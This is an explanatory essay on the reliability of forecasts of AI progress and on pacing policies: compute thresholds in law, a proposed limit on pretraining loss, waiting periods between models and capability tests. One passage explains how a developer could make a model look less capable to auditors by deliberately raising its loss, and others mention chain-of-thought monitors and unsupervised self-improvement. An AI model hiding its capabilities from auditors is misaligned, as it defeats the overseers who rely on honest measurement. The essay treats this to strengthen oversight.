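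Component counts are also a more stable measure than METR's time horizons. Anyone with a microscope can count the components on a chip, and a count of 1,000 meant much the same in 1970 as in 1975. A time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes and whom it pays to do them, and METR has already had to replace its tasks because models were solving too many.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Wright's law is a closer counterpart to a scaling law than Moore's law is. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls as a power law of the total number ever made. Like a scaling law, it does not include time as a variable, so a forecaster who wants the cost in 2035 must first predict production up to 2035.

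The two laws can be written as

Moore: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B·x^(−w)

where t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before some past date and then predicting what came next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

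The most flexible of the six formulas combined time and production. It fitted past data well but gave large and erratic errors on later data, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes cost = B·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. The researchers found that this relation held closely in their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

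Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when production growth changes. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20 percent, and that production has been doubling every two years. Both laws then predict that costs will fall 49 percent over the next six years. If production growth slows so that the next doubling takes all six years, Moore's law still predicts a 49 percent fall, but Wright's law predicts 20 percent. Forecasters of time horizons have the same problem. Horizons and training compute have grown exponentially together, so the past trend doesn't show whether horizons would keep growing at the same rate if compute growth slowed.

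### How wrong a trend forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error of a trend forecast grows with time. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. Under this assumption, a shock in one year shifts the expected cost in every later year, whereas its effect would fade if costs always returned to a fixed trend line.

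A forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. If the shocks have a standard deviation of s, there are two sources of error:

- Each future year brings a new shock with a variance of s². After t years, these add up to s²·t.
- The average of m past changes is slightly wrong, with a variance of s²/m. The forecaster repeats this mistake every year, so after t years it is t times as large and its variance is s²·t²/m.

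The total variance is therefore

s²·(t + t²/m)

The first source matters more for short forecasts and the second for long ones. They are equal when the forecast covers the same length of time as the past data.

Suppose a forecaster has six yearly changes (m = 6) and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. Two years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (2 + 4/6) = 0.67, so the standard deviation is 0.82, or a factor of 2.3 after taking the exponential. If the trend predicts a horizon of 100 hours, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true horizon is between 44 and 226 hours. Six years ahead, one standard deviation is a factor of 5.7.

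Even this is too optimistic, because the forecaster has to estimate s from the same six changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.67. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, apparently because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. The table applies their corrections to the example. The last row is approximate, since the correction for persistent shocks works less well with so few years of data.

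| Assumption | Typical error 2 years ahead | Typical error 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| s is known and shocks are independent | factor of 2.3 | factor of 5.7 |
| s is estimated from six changes | factor of 2.9 | factor of 9.4 |
| s is estimated and shocks persist | factor of 3.5 | factor of 18 |

The value of s for AI is uncertain. In Farmer and Lafond's dataset, s was 0.15 for the price of solar panels, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, and technologies that improved faster were generally more volatile. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows faster than any technology in the dataset. Extending their fitted line between volatility and rate of improvement to that growth rate gives an s of about 1, which would raise the factors in the first row to 5 and 32. This extrapolation is speculative, but it suggests that 0.5 is not a pessimistic choice.

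A large error in the predicted level can correspond to a modest error in the predicted date. If task length doubles every 196 days, an error of a factor of 5.7 is 2.5 doublings, or about 16 months. So a forecaster who is very unsure what length of task models will complete in six years may still have a useful estimate of when they will complete a month-long one.

For a forecast made ten years ahead from four years of data, and given the volatility of transistor prices, the formula gives a standard deviation of a factor of about 4, even before any correction. Moore's first forecast missed by a factor of 2, so it was more accurate than he had much reason to expect.

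### When the process itself changes

The formula assumes that the average rate of improvement and the size of the shocks stay the same, so it doesn't allow for an event like the one Moore foresaw in 1975, when a major source of progress was running out. Farmer and Lafond didn't model such breaks, but their data include several. They argue that breaks have not been large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

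That conclusion is a little too reassuring because of how they chose their sample. They started with 66 technologies and removed the 13 that had not clearly improved. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost roughly doubled or tripled. For decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both appeared in the 1950s, but only solar became dramatically cheaper. The formula describes technologies already known to be improving, and even these improved slightly more slowly than predicted at the longest horizons.

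How much past data to use also depends on whether the process has changed. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts improved with more history, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Few of their technologies had records long enough to test beyond that. By that standard, someone forecasting AI progress should use METR's whole series since 2019 and its longer doubling time. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that, on three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models best predicted held-out data. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

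By the basic formula with s = 0.5, a four-year forecast has a typical error of a factor of 3.5 with seven years of data and 5.7 with only two. But the longer series gives the smaller error only if reasoning models have not changed the process. If they have, it precisely estimates a rate that no longer applies. Showing both forecasts is more honest than choosing one, at least until there are more years of data on reasoning models.

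### Early forecasts of AI benchmarks

In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first set of predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
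|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. In the first year, models nearly reached the MATH score predicted for 2025. Steinhardt himself had thought the MATH forecasts were surprisingly high. He then paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate prediction. The 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

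The MATH forecast was hardly an extrapolation, because only a couple of models had been tested and the best had scored 6.9 percent. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3 percent on the date that settled the forecasts. If Google had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 percent on that date, and the same forecast would have been too high. Benchmark records advance in jumps, so the exact date can greatly affect how accurate a forecast appears. Hypermind's software may also have contributed to the error, because it limited how wide a range people could enter.

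Forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6 percent was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. He had listed the possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated the gain from each, much as Moore did in 1975. He was right about most of the sources but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Two successful predictions don't prove the method, but writing down his reasons let him see which were wrong.

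Steinhardt also compared the forecasts of other groups. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did about as well as he did or slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on general questions. Steinhardt ranked the AI experts behind Metaculus and himself, but ahead of the superforecasters. In their first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance to a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024, apparently because they had missed Minerva's result.

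This ranking is less reliable than it looks. The tournament asked about 2024, which was still in the future, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecasts in place of the results. That favours forecasters who think like Metaculus's users. He had also taken part in the contest he was grading. Still, knowing about recent papers plausibly helped more than general forecasting skill when a single paper could move the record by 43 points.

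### Forecasts for 2025

In a larger test, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The questions were relevant to the kind of future in the AI 2027 scenario, where AI systems speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting values, though RE-Bench's only slightly.

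| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
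| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Across the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while several scores had risen by far more than that. The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench and too pessimistic about Cybench. Epoch AI thinks some of them went wrong on Cybench because they reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. On this evidence, extrapolation works fairly well a year ahead when a benchmark has a history of scores and those scores still have some room to rise.

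The forecasters did worse on quantities outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. The revenue figure they started from was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected combined revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. This is weak evidence of a mistake, since events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often.

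These forecasters expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. But that half predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. A good one-year forecast of benchmarks therefore gives little reason to trust the same person's view of the next decade. It also supports only part of the AI 2027 scenario, because benchmark scores can rise on schedule without AI research speeding up as the scenario describes.

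Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Forecasters expected too little progress on MATH, MMLU and Cybench, and too much on SWE-bench and altered images. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak evidence that people expected more progress than occurred. Always correcting upward for past underestimates would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

Far fewer long-term forecasts have been checked against outcomes. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions about AI, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had a clear answer (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Farmer and Lafond could test 20-year forecasts because some of their cost records went back several decades. Most of the AI benchmarks in these contests are only a few years old, and models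 already score close to the maximum on several.

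## What policy can rest on uncertain forecasts

Legislators have already passed laws based on scaling, although forecasters have checked few long-range AI predictions against outcomes. Most of these rules impose duties when a developer reaches a set level of a quantity it can measure, so they don't depend on a predicted date. The laws use training compute. Pachocki's November 2026 proposal would use loss, and his critics prefer to limit research compute or impose a delay between models.

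### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute | Duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; with annual revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
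| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | With annual revenue above $500 million, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, is above all three. Crossing a threshold mostly means more testing and paperwork for the developer, and none of the laws forbids it.

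In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main case for using training compute to decide which models to regulate. More compute tends to bring more capability, and developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and to base decisions about safeguards on other evidence.

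Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold. She suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes, for example by covering the models with the most compute each year, and using an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

Several developments since then have strengthened her objection. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the American laws will no longer cover a new model of the same ability. Reinforcement learning may also transform what a model can do while adding little compute. California counts it as training compute, but if a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds reinforcement learning in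 the proportion that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, 3.75 percent, the total is 9.3 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. None of the thresholds includes the compute that users use for longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

These are good reasons not to treat a compute threshold as a measure of danger. They matter less if the threshold is used as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, because an unnecessary report is a small burden for a large company. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake, and EU law partly guards against it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law. In California, a state agency will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

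### A limit on loss

Pachocki's "common limits" would be much stricter than a reporting duty. In his post for OpenAI, he proposes that developers commit to staying within an agreed limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit. He named neither the first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

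Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit doesn't go out of date as training methods improve. Setting one also doesn't require a forecast of when models will reach it. When OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026, a limit agreed in 2025 would have started to bind years earlier than anyone had expected.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a shared measure, and each affects a limit in its own way.

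- **Developers' losses are hard to compare.** Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If it used 30 percent more tokens, a model exactly as good as OpenAI's at 0.76 would have a loss of 0.58. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Anthropic and leave OpenAI free to continue.
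- **Loss doesn't correspond to any particular task.** Nobody can explain why a limit should be 0.70 and not 0.72.
- **Loss misses advances outside pretraining.** A developer at the limit could go on improving its model through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.
- **The floor is unknown.** If developers set successive limits at equal distances, each step closer to it might allow a larger jump in ability.

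The first weakness looks fixable. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for tokens was not hard, and that Pachocki had not yet made a specific proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. They are also not very concerned about the second and fourth weaknesses, which mainly affect the choice of when to slow down, because they think the time to slow down is now. Anyone who disagrees with them about the timing still needs to address both weaknesses.

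The third is the hardest to fix. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, think post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build smarter ones without crossing the limit.

Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could cheat by raising its model's loss to make the model look less capable. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be highly capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but milder ones might work. Suppose a developer taught its model to give one token in a hundred a probability a million times too low. The average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(10⁶), or about 0.14, so a model with a loss of 0.68 would appear to have a loss of 0.82. A little more training might later undo the change. Larsen and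 colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and possibly to train the model further to check for hidden capabilities. Some cases would still be unclear, such as when a company changes its training objective for good reasons and gets a worse loss as a side effect.

Kaplan warns that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to mitigate. He says his aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and a loss limit does so only indirectly.

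There is more agreement than the criticism suggests. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all published losses, and Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in a reply quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki and his critics also agree that loss can't be the only measure. They haven't agreed on the first limit, who would judge whether a developer had crossed it, or what would justify going further. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, the limit would either become permanent or end when developers lost patience.

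### Progress that piles up behind a limit

A developer that has stopped at a loss limit still has reason to look for better training methods, because it can use them once the limit is lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused progress an overhang. A rival could steal the unused progress, or the developer could use it all at once if the limit ended or the developer broke the agreement.

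At the rates discussed earlier, effective compute could grow 15-fold during a one-year limit if developers kept buying chips (a factor of five) and improving algorithms (a factor of three). Under the published Chinchilla formula, the first model trained afterwards would remove about a third of the reducible loss in one step. Without the limit, developers might have achieved the same reduction over several models, and researchers would have had time to study each one.

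Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the delay. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Almost every way of slowing down has a version of the overhang problem. For instance, if companies moved chips from research to other uses, they could move them back.

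### Delays and limits on research compute

Anthropic has offered a different kind of rule, a minimum wait between training one model and using it to build the next. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the company has committed to waiting 14 days, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry. He also wants governments to be able to pause training or deployment. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, told a conference that models could be training their successors without human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervened.

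A waiting period is useful when forecasts disagree because it is a small burden if progress is slow and slows progress a lot if it is fast. The table shows how much longer each generation of models takes with the wait, assuming that developers need the previous model to start on the next.

| Time to build a new model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
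| 30 days | 1.5 times as long | 4 times as long |
| 10 days | 2.4 times as long | 10 times as long |

A 14-day wait hardly matters at anything like today's pace. It would matter if AI systems had shortened the development cycle to a couple of weeks, which is the case that worries Anthropic. But a developer could keep improving its current model during the wait, or call a large update a continuation of the same model, so a regulator would have to define what counts as a new model. Sellitto acknowledged that the rule would need some means of verification.

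Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute. Deciding which compute to cap is hard because the same chips run experiments, safety tests and customers' requests. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some activities so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and the public keeps access to the models. In doubtful cases they would count the work as capabilities research, because companies will relabel whatever they can. Their definition largely leaves out work that needs little compute. That seems sensible if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable inventions show their advantage mainly in large experiments, but it would be a mistake if AI systems became good at finding large improvements by reasoning alone.

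Any of these rules could shrink the US lead over China. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap by training on American models' answers. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. By this rough estimate, US companies could give up half their compute and lose about three months of their lead.

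ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would reduce the lead over Chinese developers substantially but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But a release delay doesn't slow companies' internal development, so it offers little protection against a model that is dangerous before its release.

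### Rules that depend on measured capability

Regulating what a model can do would be more direct. In safety frameworks, developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and say what safeguards they will adopt if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one test for such a capability, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

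Open Philanthropy observes that people who expect a plateau and people who expect rapid acceleration can both accept a commitment that applies only when a model passes a test. Those who expect a plateau think it will never apply. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies committed to adopt safety frameworks.

But the rules depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were not on track to fill this role. A company that wants to show a model is safe needs a test that the model fails, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that such tests are becoming scarce. It suggests measuring models on unsolved problems, which would at least stay hard for longer.

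When a measurement is noisy, a rule based on it must specify whether to use the best estimate or the upper end of the interval. Suppose safeguards were required at a time horizon of 40 hours. Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model would need safeguards if the rule used the upper end, but not if it used the best estimate. Using the upper end makes sense when safeguards are cheap and a missed danger is severe, and it gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. But it would penalize a company for METR's shortage of long tasks, which widens the interval, and any expensive safeguard would apply to many harmless models.

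Outsiders also need access to what they are judging. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster, and a safety rule can reasonably take that concern into account. One reason to want embedded inspectors is that a regulator with legal access and a duty of secrecy could review the evidence without publishing it.

### A rule that takes two years to pass

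Suppose a legislature starts work today on a rule that takes two years to come into force. Models can now complete tasks of about 40 hours at a 50 percent success rate, according to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That task length doubles every seven months on the slow trend and every 3.6 months on the fast trend. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, use the slow trend in their analysis of whether to slow AI development. A working month is 160 hours and a working year is 2,000.

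| Trend | Horizon when the rule begins | Models reach month-long tasks | Models reach year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 40 hours | never | never |
| Slow | 430 hours | after 14 months | after 39 months |
| Fast | 4,100 hours | after 7 months | after 20 months |

If models become dangerous once they can do month-long tasks, the rule comes too late on both trends, and legislators don't need to settle which trend is right. They need something faster than a law that takes two years, such as emergency powers or a voluntary agreement. If the danger starts with year-long tasks, the rule arrives 15 months early on the slow trend and four months late on the fast one, so whether it works depends on which trend holds.

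How long a legislature can wait for clearer evidence depends on which trend holds. On the slow trend, it can start legislating when models manage 186-hour tasks and still have the rule in force before they reach year-long tasks. On the fast trend, it should have started when models managed 20-hour tasks, which they have already passed.

The gap shrinks if the rule can take effect more quickly. If the legislature passes a general law now and lets a regulator impose the safeguards within six months of a finding, the regulator would have to act at about 1,100 hours on the slow trend and 630 on the fast one, a difference of less than a factor of two. Building the capacity to act quickly may therefore be more useful than a better forecast. However, legislators would be giving an agency considerable power before they know how it will need to use it.

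Time horizons are a poor guide to danger, since a model might help someone make a weapon in an afternoon, but the same calculation works for any measure that grows at a roughly constant rate.

### Deciding when the range is wide

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, allows that progress up to 2030 could plateau for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

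A wide range doesn't always matter to the decision. Suppose a measure costs c, the harm it addresses would cost H, and the measure would prevent a share r of that harm. It is worth taking if the probability of the harm is greater than

c / (r × H)

The next table illustrates this with invented costs. The harm would cost 100, each measure would prevent half of it, and experts put the probability of the harm between 10 and 40 percent.

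| Cost of the measure | Worth taking if the probability is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Take it, whichever expert is right |
| 10 | 20% | Depends on the forecast |
| 30 | 60% | Don't take it, whichever expert is right |

Better forecasts are valuable only in the middle row. The first row probably includes requiring developers to report incidents, requiring them to publish losses together with training compute, and protecting employees who report dangers. These measures would be useful even if progress stopped, because current models already cause incidents. Fist and Khan call such steps "low-regret" and argue for preparing now to make a slowdown possible, without yet deciding to slow down. They concede that shortages of compute or data could keep progress at its current rate even as AI takes over more research.

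The formula is less useful when the possible harm is human extinction. If H is large enough, almost any probability justifies almost any measure, and the answer depends entirely on numbers that nobody can estimate. A fair comparison also has to include the measure's own worst outcomes. For example, a halt that failed to bind a reckless competitor could increase the risk of extinction.

Acting too early has ordinary drawbacks too. Fist and Khan mention new cures and cheap robotic labour among the benefits that a slowdown could postpone, and a year's delay in a successful treatment causes deaths just as an accident does. An early rule can also write the wrong measure into law. A strict limit on pretraining compute written in 2023 would not have covered most of the progress from reasoning models, and it would have given companies another reason to seek gains where it didn't apply. If the predicted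 danger then failed to appear, legislators might be slower to believe the next warning.

Acting too late is harder to reverse than acting too early. Once a developer releases a model's parameters or a thief steals them, anyone with a copy can keep it, and a later law can't recall it. Until a law passes, voluntary promises may not be an adequate substitute. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, said the call to pace frontier AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

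Waiting for a large enough lead over China could postpone action indefinitely. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. Policymakers who mean to slow down once the lead is safe could say now how many months of lead that requires and who will measure it.
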